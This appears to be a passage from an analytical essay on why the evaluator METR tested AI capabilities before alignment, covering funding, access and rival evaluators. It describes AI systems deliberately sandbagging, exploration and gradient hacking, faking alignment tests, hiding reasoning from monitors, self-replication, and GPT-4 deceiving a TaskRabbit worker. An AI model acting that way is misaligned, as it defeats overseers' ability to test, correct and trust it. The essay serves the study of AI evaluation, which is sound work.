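This requirement connects the agreement explanation to the detection explanation. In 2023, a skeptic would have been reassured by a model's good behavior on an alignment test, while someone who feared deception would have expected a deceptive model to behave the same way. Both would have interpreted a model's failure to open a cloud account in much the same way. So even an evaluator who trusted alignment tests would have had a reason to base the shared trigger on capability tests if other people distrusted alignment tests.

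Alignment plays a minor role in METR's proposal. To handle a model that could replicate, a developer would need strong information security "and/or assurance of alignment, in the longer run". The proposal mainly describes the danger that hostile states or terrorists could release such a model as an unusually adaptable computer worm. It mentions only briefly, in parentheses, that a model might steal its own weights. A year earlier, in an advertisement aimed at people who feared misalignment, the team had described much the same tests as a search for what kept models from seizing power. The stated reason for the tests had since moved toward one that more readers would accept. The agreement explanation predicts this change, but the change also makes METR's public documents an uncertain guide to what its staff feared most.

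Some of the most worried readers rejected the compromise. One critic argued that meeting in the middle is not always the best response to disagreement, since nobody would negotiate with a murderer over how many limbs to lose. Another suggested it would be more accurate to say only that such policies were a good compromise with people more optimistic than oneself. METR revised its text in October 2023 after readers worried that it presented the policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. The new version says that they are no substitute for regulation and that views on pausing varied within ARC Evals. A capability trigger could therefore unite people willing to let development continue for the time being, but it offered less to those who wanted to stop at once.

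### The evaluation that carries the weight

By May 2024 METR was advertising for engineers to work on a new project to evaluate AI R&D. Two months later Barnes told Filan that METR wanted to run whichever evaluation was "most load-bearing for why we think AI systems are safe". For the models of 2024 that meant capability evaluations, but in future it might mean other kinds.

She expected much the same sequence as Clymer and colleagues, in which developers argue first that a model is unable to do serious harm, then that safeguards control it, and finally that it can be trusted. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would stop the model, and she treated a capability evaluation as a control evaluation with no safeguards in place. Control stops being enough when people can no longer tell whether an action was harmful even after studying it at length, or when the model does far more than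 anyone can check. At that point developers need evidence that the model isn't trying to do harm.

Barnes had not worked out a full program for collecting that evidence, but she listed a number of possible tests:

- Look for obviously bad behavior first, including reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. She worried that people would skip this step and go straight to elaborate theories of deception.
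- Measure how large a leap the model can make from its training to new situations, such as noticing that a different behavior would now earn more reward.
- Train a model to be deceptive on purpose, put it through the developer's normal training, and see whether the deception survives.
- Start with an ordinary model and measure how much prompting or training it takes to make it misbehave.
- Find out how much the model knows about its own training, for instance which stage it has reached.

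These were tricky and subtle, she said, but "it's really not like we have nothing".

Filan objected that a misaligned model could fake its way through such tests. Barnes replied that it would have to fake its behavior in a very particular pattern. Researchers would be suspicious if they could not train a model to misbehave at all, or if a badly behaved model became perfect as soon as it saw its first example of good behavior. To fool them, a model would need to work out where it was in training and what people expected to see at that point, and testers can measure whether a model is able to do that.

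Eventually a model will be able to carry out a deceptive scheme despite monitoring and restrictions. Barnes hoped that by then AI systems would have done far more alignment research than people had, and she used an imaginary ten-point scale of ability to explain why this might happen in time. In her example, a model needs 5 points to do a great deal of alignment research and 6 to carry out an elaborate deceptive scheme, and monitoring and restrictions set it back two points compared with the best possible help. Developers can give a 5-point model every help with its research, while a model scheming under restrictions would need 8 points, which leaves a three-point margin. The numbers are only an illustration, and the argument would fail if the skills needed for alignment research turned out to be harder than those needed for deception.

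She worried more that the evidence would be ambiguous. If a model fails to learn something, it may be resisting, or the researchers may have chosen poor training settings. She expected many odd signs and no prior agreement on which should make a developer stop. In the detection explanation, detection is difficult because a model could deceive evaluators perfectly, which would make alignment tests worthless. Her worry also implies that detection is difficult, but ambiguous results are a reason to run more tests and to decide beforehand what would count as a failure.

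### Sandbagging and the limits of training

Barnes argued that the models of 2024 were not deliberately sandbagging, but she also told Filan that sandbagging in a loose sense is almost the norm. Models give up on tasks they could do, or stop to ask a question when there is no user to answer it.

She distinguished two ways in which a future model might do it on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) never tries the successful strategy, so training never rewards it. She guessed that current models could do this if told to. Her remedy, which Balesni and colleagues also discuss, was to train the model on demonstrations. In gradient hacking, the model would have to organize its own thinking so that even training on correct examples failed to change it as intended. She thought this was very difficult and would probably come much later.

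The remedy for exploration hacking does not cover abilities that no person has, because nobody can demonstrate them. For other abilities, Barnes thought evaluators could find out what a model was able to do even if it would otherwise hide it. She saw this as the foundation for alignment and control evaluations too, since both depend on knowing what the model can do. This gave METR a reason to start with capability even if it eventually aimed to test alignment.

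A speaker in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion of METR's proposal, reasoned similarly. The speaker called AI systems interfering with their own evaluations "a big problem", but thought testers could mostly handle it by checking whether the systems were capable of interfering. Checking for that capability is probably easier than stopping a system that has it from interfering. Here too, testers could for a time use a capability test to answer a question that seems to be about intentions.

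### Safety margins and practical limits

Barnes, who said that AI R&D was not really a threat in its own right, also described two ways to decide when to raise the alarm about it. The timing matters if models that speed up AI research make every other danger arrive sooner. Evaluators can define the dangerous ability and set the alarm a margin below it. Or they can build the hardest task that a model could clearly pass before becoming dangerous, treat success on it as the alarm, and replace it with harder tasks as they become more confident.

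Both methods require a scale on which a step near the bottom means the same as a step near the top. In July 2024, she thought the lack of such a scale was the main obstacle, and she suggested that the time a task takes a person might work as one. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is such a scale, so it began at least partly as a tool for setting safety margins.

Other reasons for METR's choice of tasks were practical. Testers can often check automatically whether software works, and they can reset the computer and try again. Wet-lab biology experiments are slow and expensive. Tests of manipulation need new human subjects each time, with realistic incentives. Evaluators also can't let a model commit real crimes, so they have to invent a harmless equivalent, which may not be close enough to the real thing.

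Software tasks also had problems. Difficult ones required expert engineers, who are scarce, and the results could be misleading. One Anthropic research engineer spent a whole test on an ambitious approach that failed, and got no score. Barnes also warned that tasks chosen because they are quick and easy to build tend to be easy for models.

Convenience explains a good deal about why METR tested software engineering rather than biology or persuasion, but much less about why it tested capability rather than alignment. Apollo Research tested alignment with an insider-trading scenario that also ran entirely in text on a computer, with simulated colleagues, and the testers could repeat it as often as they liked.

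### How the reasons changed

In an interview recorded in February 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Barnes told Rob Wiblin that METR had been thinking about alignment and control "the whole time" but had so far evaluated only dangerous capabilities. It was just beginning work on alignment and control evaluations, and it also wanted to explain publicly why the argument that models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities would not last much longer. The team had described this order in 2022, and Barnes had given Filan the same reason for moving beyond capability tests.

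A change in how models worked had also weakened part of Barnes's earlier argument. In 2024 she had dismissed deliberate sandbagging partly because a model would have to plan it silently, within the computation that produces a single token (a word or part of one). OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, could write 20,000 tokens of reasoning that outside testers never saw. In that reasoning, it might recognize one of METR's tests, guess that OpenAI would not want a high score for dangerous abilities, and decide to do a mediocre job. Barnes didn't think this was likely, but she was concerned that a harmless model and a dangerous one that hid its ability would now produce the same test result.

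To trust a capability test, METR therefore needed evidence about what the model was trying to do. Barnes proposed that METR build a classifier, a program that would scan a model's reasoning for scheming or unreadable text. A company could run the classifier privately and publish only the results, but the company would also have to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would teach it to hide such reasoning. The check would catch only blatant cases, but it would be useful as long as models could not plan elaborately without writing the plan down.

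Barnes was more optimistic about detection here than the detection explanation would suggest. By 2025 she expected a period when models would scheme and people would be able to catch them, whereas safety researchers used to fear that AI would go straight from being too weak to scheme to being clever enough to hide it. She worried that developers might then dismiss the evidence as noise, train the model to stop showing the behavior, and carry on as before.

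Her view of AI R&D had become firmer. She now called its automation "approximately sufficient and approximately necessary" for really dangerous things to happen. She thought it was roughly sufficient because AI could then advance faster than people could follow, and roughly necessary because the first dangerous models would probably lack some of the skills needed to take over, and could acquire them by doing AI research.

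Yet she did not like AI R&D as the basis for a law. There is no sharp line between it and ordinary coding tools, and a person who isn't already afraid of AI progress has no particular reason to fear more of it. She preferred rules that require a safeguard once a model reaches a certain level, because "a broader group of people can get on board with" them. A desire for broad agreement therefore fits METR's support for conditional rules much better than it fits the choice to test AI R&D. That choice makes most sense for evaluators who already think rapid AI progress is dangerous.

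In 2026 Barnes said that METR's goal is to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. It pursues this by continually assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and by being an independent source that aims "to explain not persuade". She hoped that METR could find flaws in companies' alignment work and other safeguards, help make warning incidents public, and advise governments if they became more willing to act.

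She believed this had been the broad idea throughout, but said that her memory was not great and that she might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments. Such commitments were indeed central to the 2022 advertisement, the 2023 talk and the September 2023 proposal, but they are missing from her 2026 summary. The documents from 2022 and 2023 are therefore a better guide to the reasons for the early choice.

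None of this testimony helps much in assessing the demand explanation. People rarely say, or even notice, that they chose a topic because funders or companies would support it, so Barnes's silence on the point is little evidence either way about whether money and access mattered a great deal.

### Estimates of the risk

When Wiblin asked Barnes in 2025 whether she put the risk of a bad outcome at about 30%, she answered that she usually said "something like 50/50" on whether things would broadly go well. The bad outcomes included war and AI takeover, but also futures that slowly went wrong or became locked into a poor state, so not all of them were obvious disasters for people alive today.

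This was a change from METR's early policy work, when Barnes and her colleagues imagined keeping the total risk of catastrophe from AI below 1%. With several companies, each would have to stay somewhat below that, and any single release could carry a risk of only perhaps 0.1%. By 2025 she did not think the world was on course for anything like this, and she wondered whether METR should instead look for basic measures that could reduce the risk from 30% to 20%.

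She blamed the 50% on companies' failure to coordinate and people's difficulty in taking small probabilities seriously, so it should not be read as a measure of how hard she thinks alignment is. She said that many of her colleagues at OpenAI, when she was there, would admit under careful questioning to a 10% or 20% chance that their work would lead to everyone's death, but the number did not seem to affect what they did. She also thought that researchers were neglecting useful alignment work, and wanted more research on debate, in which copies of a model argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check directly. She believes that alignment is unsolved and that the world is handling it badly, but this does not imply that she thinks nobody can detect misalignment.

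Christiano, who helped design responsible scaling policies in 2023, gave separate estimates for some of these possibilities in April of that year. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years. The fear is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. This fear concerns whether developers can achieve alignment more than whether a test would reveal that they had failed.

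Two people who joined METR more recently have expressed their views more in words than in numbers. Ajeya Cotra used to lead technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy and now works on risk assessment at METR, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. In 2022 she argued that the most straightforward way to train very powerful AI would probably lead to a takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. She, too, was writing mainly about how hard alignment is to achieve.

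Ryan Greenblatt comes closer to the detection explanation. In 2024, he and Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research, argued that companies should make sure their models could not cause a catastrophe even if the models were scheming, partly because this is easier to test than whether a model is scheming. But Greenblatt was not at METR when it chose its first tests, so his reasons cannot explain that choice.

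Barnes and Christiano supported the same capability triggers, although they gave different estimates of somewhat different outcomes. This is only weak evidence for the agreement explanation, because both were very worried by most people's standards. The people whose consent mattered most were those who thought the danger was remote, and METR's 2023 proposal describes their position without quoting any of them. The companies' actions are more informative. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted policies of roughly this kind, although Barnes told Filan that she wanted companies to be much clearer about when they would stop.

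## Funding, government demand and access: which came first

If the demand explanation is right, the grants, requests or offers of access should have come before the plans. Dates are a better test of this than Barnes's interviews, which contain little about money.

To confirm the explanation, we would need to find someone with money, authority or access who preferred capability tests to alignment tests and made that known before the evaluators chose what to test. An early donor alone would not confirm it, because every organization needs money before it can hire anyone.

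### From the 2022 plan to the first tests

In *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, posted before December 2022, ARC Evals described its plan to evaluate capability first and alignment later. It had an office in Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley for effective altruists (who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) and longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future). Worry about misalignment was common in these circles, so the team's neighbors and likely donors had no obvious reason to prefer capability tests.

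The team did want to share its results with AI companies, though. It hoped to end up with either clear barriers that stopped current models from gaining power or "scary demos" of a model getting past them. Either would help persuade a company to make a promise. So the team was thinking about demand from the start, but it expected to have to create that demand.

Access came next, when OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The tests became public in March 2023. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, describes the best-known result, in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with a vision impairment and convinced a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

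Because the companies required secrecy, it is unclear when they first offered access. METR still sorts information about its funding and its relationships with companies into six levels, from public to known only by a few staff (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). An early offer could have influenced the 2022 plan without leaving a public trace. This possibility is probably the best remaining argument that demand explains the original choice.

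### Evaluators who set out to create demand

In her talk in early 2023, Barnes described how evaluators might get governments to require their tests. She noted that regulation has had very large effects on industries such as nuclear energy and gene editing, though not always good ones. She proposed writing good standards before policymakers became much involved, persuading some friendly companies to adopt them, and then asking governments to make them mandatory. She thought officials would be happy to use work that others had already done.

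ARC Evals wrote on its early website that it was considering safety standards for AI models, along with certificates for companies that met them. Under these standards, a model that could replicate itself might have to be well protected against theft, closely monitored and reliably aligned. The team thought these requirements could increase companies' incentives to do alignment research, so testing for the capability was partly a way to create demand for that research.

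In July 2023, leading AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), gives five areas that deserve significant attention when companies test major new models:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks;
- cyber capabilities;
- the effects of models' interaction with other systems and use of tools;
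- models' capacity to copy themselves, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

ARC Evals took credit for the fourth in a job advertisement from late 2023, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*. It wrote that thanks to its work, people now took it for granted that someone should test for autonomous replication, and gave the pledge as an example. It also said that its work had inspired several leading companies to build their own evaluation teams, and that Anthropic had credited it for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

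The claim about the pledge is plausible, although an organization that is hiring has a reason to exaggerate its influence. Replication was an unusual thing to test for, and ARC Evals had tested two companies' models for it a few months earlier. Others were promoting the idea too. Shevlane and colleagues had listed "self-proliferation" among the dangerous capabilities in May 2023, in a paper whose many contributors included staff of several AI companies. That paper was not fully independent of ARC Evals, since its contributors also included Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center.

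The other four areas are also evidence against the demand explanation. If ARC Evals had chosen its work based on what the US government wanted, biology or hacking would have been more obvious choices than replication. None of the five areas is about deception or misalignment, so the government's preferences might help explain why evaluators in general tested capability, but not why this team chose replication.

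The British government was also becoming a customer for evaluations. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute later used METR's task standard, a common format for sharing test tasks between groups. Here again, the evaluator had developed its product before a government adopted it.

### The grants

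The earliest grants on record were small. By July 2023 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had recommended $220,000 for ARC Evals. According to Giving What We Can, Longview liked ARC Evals' plan to test whether models can do extremely dangerous things and, if they can, require strong guarantees that they won't. ARC Evals had published that plan the year before. As of July 2023, the team could have used millions of dollars more over the next 18 months.

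A much larger request came that November from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. It offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that measure how well agents perform consequential real-world work, and had awarded $25 million by the time it closed the program in July 2024. It wanted to know whether agents could soon replace people in major professions, cause large-scale destruction, or hugely speed up AI research.

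Open Philanthropy explicitly ruled out projects that measured models' alignment or values, and projects on whether agents refuse harmful requests. It wanted to learn how competent agents were when they did not refuse. This is written evidence of the funder preference that the demand explanation needs, but it came about a year after ARC Evals had made its choice. The exclusion also applied to only one program, so it does not show that Open Philanthropy thought alignment tests were worthless.

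Open Philanthropy's reason for wanting capability benchmarks closely resembles the agreement explanation. It cited a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts worried about AI and skeptical experts made the same predictions about scores on existing benchmarks but still disagreed about the danger. It wanted tests hard enough that a high score would alarm the skeptics and a low one would reassure the worried, at least for a while. Evaluators' work can therefore reflect their funders' desire to settle disagreements as well as their own.

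The request may also have influenced METR's time horizon measure. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks with continuous scales, so that scores would rise gradually as models improved. It suggested, among other things, starting with a task that takes an expert about five hours and adding simpler, quicker ones. The request came eight months before Barnes told Filan that human working time might serve as a scale, and more than a year before METR published its time horizon results. But Barnes had commented on a draft of the request, and Anthropic's scaling policy already described replication tests made of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The idea was circulating among an evaluator, a company and a funder, and it isn't clear from the dates who had it first.

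Most of the recipients were not trying to become evaluators like METR. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based work done by software engineers, managers and accountants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web-based tasks*. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* criticized a $1,045,620 grant to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark, because the professor in charge was building agents and so advancing the technology. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that better benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI and decided that the benefits were greater. A smaller companion program, for studies of how language models would affect the world, gave out $2 million before Coefficient Giving closed it in May 2024.

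METR's first large grant came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the nonprofit TED organizes. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Each partner continued its existing work, with RAND mainly testing for misuse and METR for autonomy.

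The funder's description emphasizes misuse. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) begins with phishing emails and the possibility of chemical and biological weapons, and later mentions autonomy as one of the "less obvious risks". A team that only wanted to match its donors' concerns would have moved toward RAND's subject. METR may still have adjusted its plans during the application process, which can take a long time for a grant of this size.

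Open Philanthropy continued to fund this kind of work in 2025. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder benchmarks, better evaluation methods and ways to give outside testers access to models, with applications due by April 1. In September, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for RAND's part of Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the funder's entry.

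The European Union took a broader view of what to test. By May 2025 the European Commission had invited bids for €9 million of technical support, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and harms to society, and the sixth is for software to test agents. Contractors would run workshops on how each kind of harm could happen, propose thresholds, build private tests for the Commission and brief it regularly on new developments. METR now has a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss of control. METR probably won the contract through this tender, since the subject is the same, but it does not say so.

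The table sets each request or grant beside METR's related work.

| Request or grant | Date | Related work by ARC Evals or METR | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments include self-replication | July 2023 | Tests GPT-4 and Claude for replication | By March 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy asks for agent benchmarks with a continuous scale | November 2023 | Builds replication tasks for agents | 2022 to 2023 |
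| | | Publishes time horizons | March 2025 |
| Audacious Project gives METR about $17 million | October 2024 | Recruits for a project to evaluate AI R&D | May 2024 |
| European Commission seeks help with loss of control | By May 2025 | Begins work on alignment and control evaluations | By February 2025 |

Of the work in the table, only the time horizon work began after a request for something similar. METR had started the rest before the requests were made. This is evidence against the simplest version of the demand explanation, although the table can only include requests that became public.

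### People on both sides

The funders' choices were not independent of ARC Evals' own, so they are not a second opinion on them. If Open Philanthropy had examined the field and independently decided that capability tests were the most useful kind, this would have suggested that ARC Evals had chosen well, or at least that its reasoning was common.

Holden Karnofsky advised ARC Evals in 2022 and 2023 while helping to lead Open Philanthropy, and he later joined Anthropic, whose models METR tests. Ajeya Cotra ran the 2023 request for benchmarks and wrote most of it. The request disclosed that she was married to Christiano. It gave METR's task suite as an example of an eligible project, and those who commented on it included Barnes, Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra and Greenblatt have since joined METR.

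The field was small, and a funder that wanted good benchmarks had reason to consult the people building them, so none of this is evidence of bad faith. But when people who have discussed a question for years give the same answer, their agreement counts as little more than one opinion. Their close contact also makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. Open Philanthropy's request may have encouraged METR to continue with agent tasks, but METR's founder had given the funder feedback on a draft.

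### METR's money and its free access

METR does not accept money from AI companies. Its listed supporters include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute, Longview and the Audacious Project. The list is incomplete and does not include Open Philanthropy. The European contract provides a small part of METR's income.

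METR has also become stricter about donations from individuals. In an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR's current rule, in *Why donate?*, bars any gift made or directed by AI company employees.

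However, companies do give METR free use of their models, in amounts it calls "significant". Some allow this for general research as well as for evaluations they have agreed to. A company can therefore hurt METR by withdrawing access, even if it has never paid METR. Donors can't easily replace that access, because developers can withhold their models however much grant funding METR has.

Refusing company money also makes METR more dependent on its other donors. Barnes wrote that METR needs staff who understand the newest safety research, and that these people could work at AI companies, where pay was rising rapidly. Hiring was the main limit on METR's output, and fundraising partly limited hiring. METR therefore has good reason to care which of its results donors notice.

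### What an outsider can measure

Access affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Anyone who can send requests to a model can give it a task and score the answer. To find out why the model behaves as it does, a tester may need to read its private reasoning, learn what its training rewarded, or see how it acts when the company's own staff use it. Only the developer can provide that access.

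If companies give outsiders little more than a public interface, evaluators will tend to measure performance even when they would rather study alignment. This version of the demand explanation does not require any funder to prefer capability tests.

The GPT-4 test shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. In a 2024 note, METR said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody had formally promised to consider them before release. OpenAI had also not allowed it to fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in these areas had held back the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the final model before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

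Limited access was a problem for capability tests too. ARC Evals wanted to use failure as evidence of safety, but without fine-tuning it couldn't be sure that a model had failed for lack of ability. Limited access also made many alignment tests harder to run, but some, such as Apollo Research's insider-trading scenario, need no special access.

Since then, the models companies use internally have become a larger part of the problem. In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said she did not want an arbitrarily large gap between what companies have internally and what outsiders have meaningfully overseen. A test of a public model gives little information about a stronger one that the company's staff are already using.

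In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR much more access for its Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they let it test their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. They also stated that they had not deliberately trained models to make their reasoning look legible. Such training could make the reasoning a poor guide to what a model is doing. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring software.

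METR could hardly have gathered this evidence through a public interface, and it said its access let it state its conclusions without caveats that earlier projects had needed. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one.

Better access therefore coincided with more work on alignment, as the demand explanation predicts. But Barnes had said in February 2025, a year before the pilot, that this work was beginning. Access probably affected how much METR could find out, and when, more than it affected METR's interest in the subject.

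### Who uses the time horizon?

A line of work can also continue because it gets attention. METR's time horizon graph became famous, and the essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (June 2026) argues that the wrong people benefited. Its author had built one of the tasks in METR's suite and was now "less proud" of having done such work.

The essayist looked at public uses of the graph. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that optimists treated it as proof that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety saw it as a warning. In an Atlantic article on whether the AI boom was a bubble, Rogé Karma cited the graph as evidence that it was not. Two partners at the investment firm Sequoia called the performance of long-running agents the one exponential curve to bet on. They projected that agents would reliably do a day of an expert's work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's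 work by 2037.

The argument is that the harms of AI do not fall equally on these readers. Companies and investors gain when AI automates work, while everyone else faces job losses and the risk of catastrophe. Even accurate information can therefore leave the public worse off if it mainly helps companies and investors. The essayist thought that most people who use AI every day already had a good sense of what it could do.

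The graph might also help bring about the progress it measures. The essayist compared it to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that the law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies invested enough to avoid falling behind it.

The essay exempts most of METR's other work from its criticism. For example, a test of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning implies that developers should keep that reasoning easy to monitor, whereas the time horizon doesn't point to any particular action. The essay also concedes that governments seem to use the results and are probably closer to their citizens' interests than companies are.

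One reader replied that METR published the graph only in March 2025, so it could not have influenced models released before then. The trend METR reported goes back to 2019, so the graph cannot explain its first six years. The reader also argued that progress follows scaling laws regardless of what anyone wants. These laws relate a model's ability to its size, data and computing power. This second argument is weaker, because scaling laws describe what companies get for a given investment, but companies still decide how much to invest, and a persuasive graph could affect that decision.

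The reply also gave examples of the graph's use in safety work. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, used it to estimate when AI might automate coding. METR used an aggressive extrapolation of time horizons to argue that development beyond GPT-5.1 would pose low risk for the following six months, at least from the threats it was studying. So the results help evaluators judge danger, though investors may use them more.

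The essay draws on a handful of prominent articles and, by its own account, leaves out much of the coverage and anything that is not public. The articles show that investors cite the graph, but not that they invested more because of it.

Even if the criticism is correct, METR's funders were not the people who gained most. The graph's fame also can't explain the $17 million grant, which came five months before METR published the graph. Attention could still have helped the work continue, because a result that impresses donors brings in money for staff who can extend it. METR lists the time horizon first among its achievements on its donation page and describes it as "now central" to forecasts of when AI will transform the world.

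But the attention paid to time horizons has not kept METR working on them alone. The Frontier Risk Report is listed second on METR's donation page and was the main focus of METR's progress report for March to June 2026. That progress report covered the time horizon work only in a note on how modelling assumptions affect the results.

### Why the work grew

The dates make it unlikely that any public grant or government request caused the choice made in 2022. They are much weaker evidence about why capability testing grew into a large field, because funders can change what a field does without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two five-person teams start in the same year, one testing capability and the other alignment. Donors like the first team's results, so it grows to 40 people while the second grows to 10. Four-fifths of the field now works on capability, although half of the founders chose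 alignment and nobody switched.

Funding may have driven some of the growth in capability testing after 2023. Open Philanthropy's $25 million for agent benchmarks drew in university researchers who might otherwise have worked on something else, and Audacious Project funding let METR expand. The amount of capability testing in 2024 or 2025 is therefore a poor measure of how many evaluators thought misalignment was too hard to detect.

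In its 2024 note, METR said that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluations, and that it did not need to become an auditor to do so. Whether it would do more formal testing of companies' models depended partly on whether governments required companies to give access, whether governments preferred to run the tests themselves, and whether companies wanted to work with METR and would let it see enough.

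## Evaluators that chose misuse or deception instead

Other groups besides METR were deciding what to test in 2023. Apollo Research began with deception. The British institute began with a broad list of dangers, many of them forms of misuse, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, concentrated on biology. They all worked with much the same models, and some had the same funders, so their choices form a rough natural experiment. If weak models or immature methods had made capability the only sensible thing to measure, Apollo Research should have measured it too.

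### Apollo Research and deception

Apollo Research launched two months after ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude became public. In its founding statement, Apollo Research said it would concentrate on deception and the abilities deception requires, while ARC Evals covered a large range of capabilities. Apollo Research called its approach "narrow and deep" and considered the two teams' work complementary.

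The founders argued for starting with deception because a developer who can detect it can use that result to improve the next round of training, and can hold a deceptive model back from release. Detection would also give lawmakers concrete failures to look at. With good audits, developers could make repeated attempts at alignment in relative safety. Without them, the first attempt might have to succeed.

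Apollo Research's founders made this case even though they expected sufficiently capable models to be able to "fool all behavioral evaluations". The detection explanation attributes nearly the same belief to METR, but at Apollo Research it led to more work on detection. The team put part of its effort into interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, because it thought strong claims about deception would need evidence of a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), from Apollo Research, later made the same argument about audits in general. The founders admitted that interpretability could not yet handle the most advanced models. They promised that if their tools proved inadequate, they would say so publicly and argue against building potentially dangerous models.

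So an evaluator who expects models to defeat behavioral tests still has to decide whether a better method could be ready in time. METR and Apollo Research may have disagreed about that, but this is uncertain because Apollo understood that METR, then called ARC Evals, also meant to use interpretability eventually.

The founders also accepted the premise of the sufficiency explanation. They thought the models of 2023 could not cause the harms that worried them most. They saw this as a reason to start early, because experiments that might produce a deceptive model were still fairly safe and could warn of dangers to come.

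In practice, the first steps of Apollo Research's plan looked much like METR's. When a reader asked whether it would test models' ability to deceive or their inclination to do so, the answer was both, starting with ability. The team would first give a model plenty of help and see whether it had the components of deception, such as awareness of its own situation. It would then test whether the model could deceive more generally, and only after that withdraw the help to see whether the model deceived anyway. The founders compared a test of components to finding that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. Tests of these components later turned out to predict scheming poorly, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

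Money was available for this work. In June 2023, a month after Apollo Research launched, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for its startup costs. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes the purpose as research on how to evaluate whether models are aligned and safe, with a focus on interpretability and deception. The amount was about seven times the $220,000 that Longview had recommended for ARC Evals by July, though neither figure is an organization's whole budget. The grant is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators measured capability because nobody would pay for anything else. Apollo Research had published its plan before the award. It also hoped that evaluations might become a business. Its 2023 funding appeal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, describes a plan to become a public benefit corporation, a company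 with a stated social purpose, and mentions that it was considering private investment.

*Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that Apollo Research had presented its insider-trading experiment to government and company leaders by November 2023. Demand may then have shifted its focus somewhat toward capabilities. Apollo's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gave its mission as auditing for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, with deceptive alignment first. Britain's AI Safety Institute hired it to build tests of deceptive capabilities. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*, which records a further grant of $2,178,700, lists capability evaluations first among the group's activities.

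### The British institute's wider list

The British institute (AISI) serves a government that must worry about criminals and hostile states as well as misaligned models, and its early tests reflected this. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed models in four areas: knowledge of chemistry and biology, hacking, agents' ability to work alone, and how easily users could get around the models' safeguards. Only the work on agents resembled METR's, and none of the areas dealt with models' own goals. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and made its tests harder as models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

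The UK AI Security Institute turned to replication later, publishing RepliBench in April 2025. Its 86 tasks cover the steps of autonomous replication, from obtaining resources and copying out a model's weights to keeping the copies running. Of the five models tested, the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running. The researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating.

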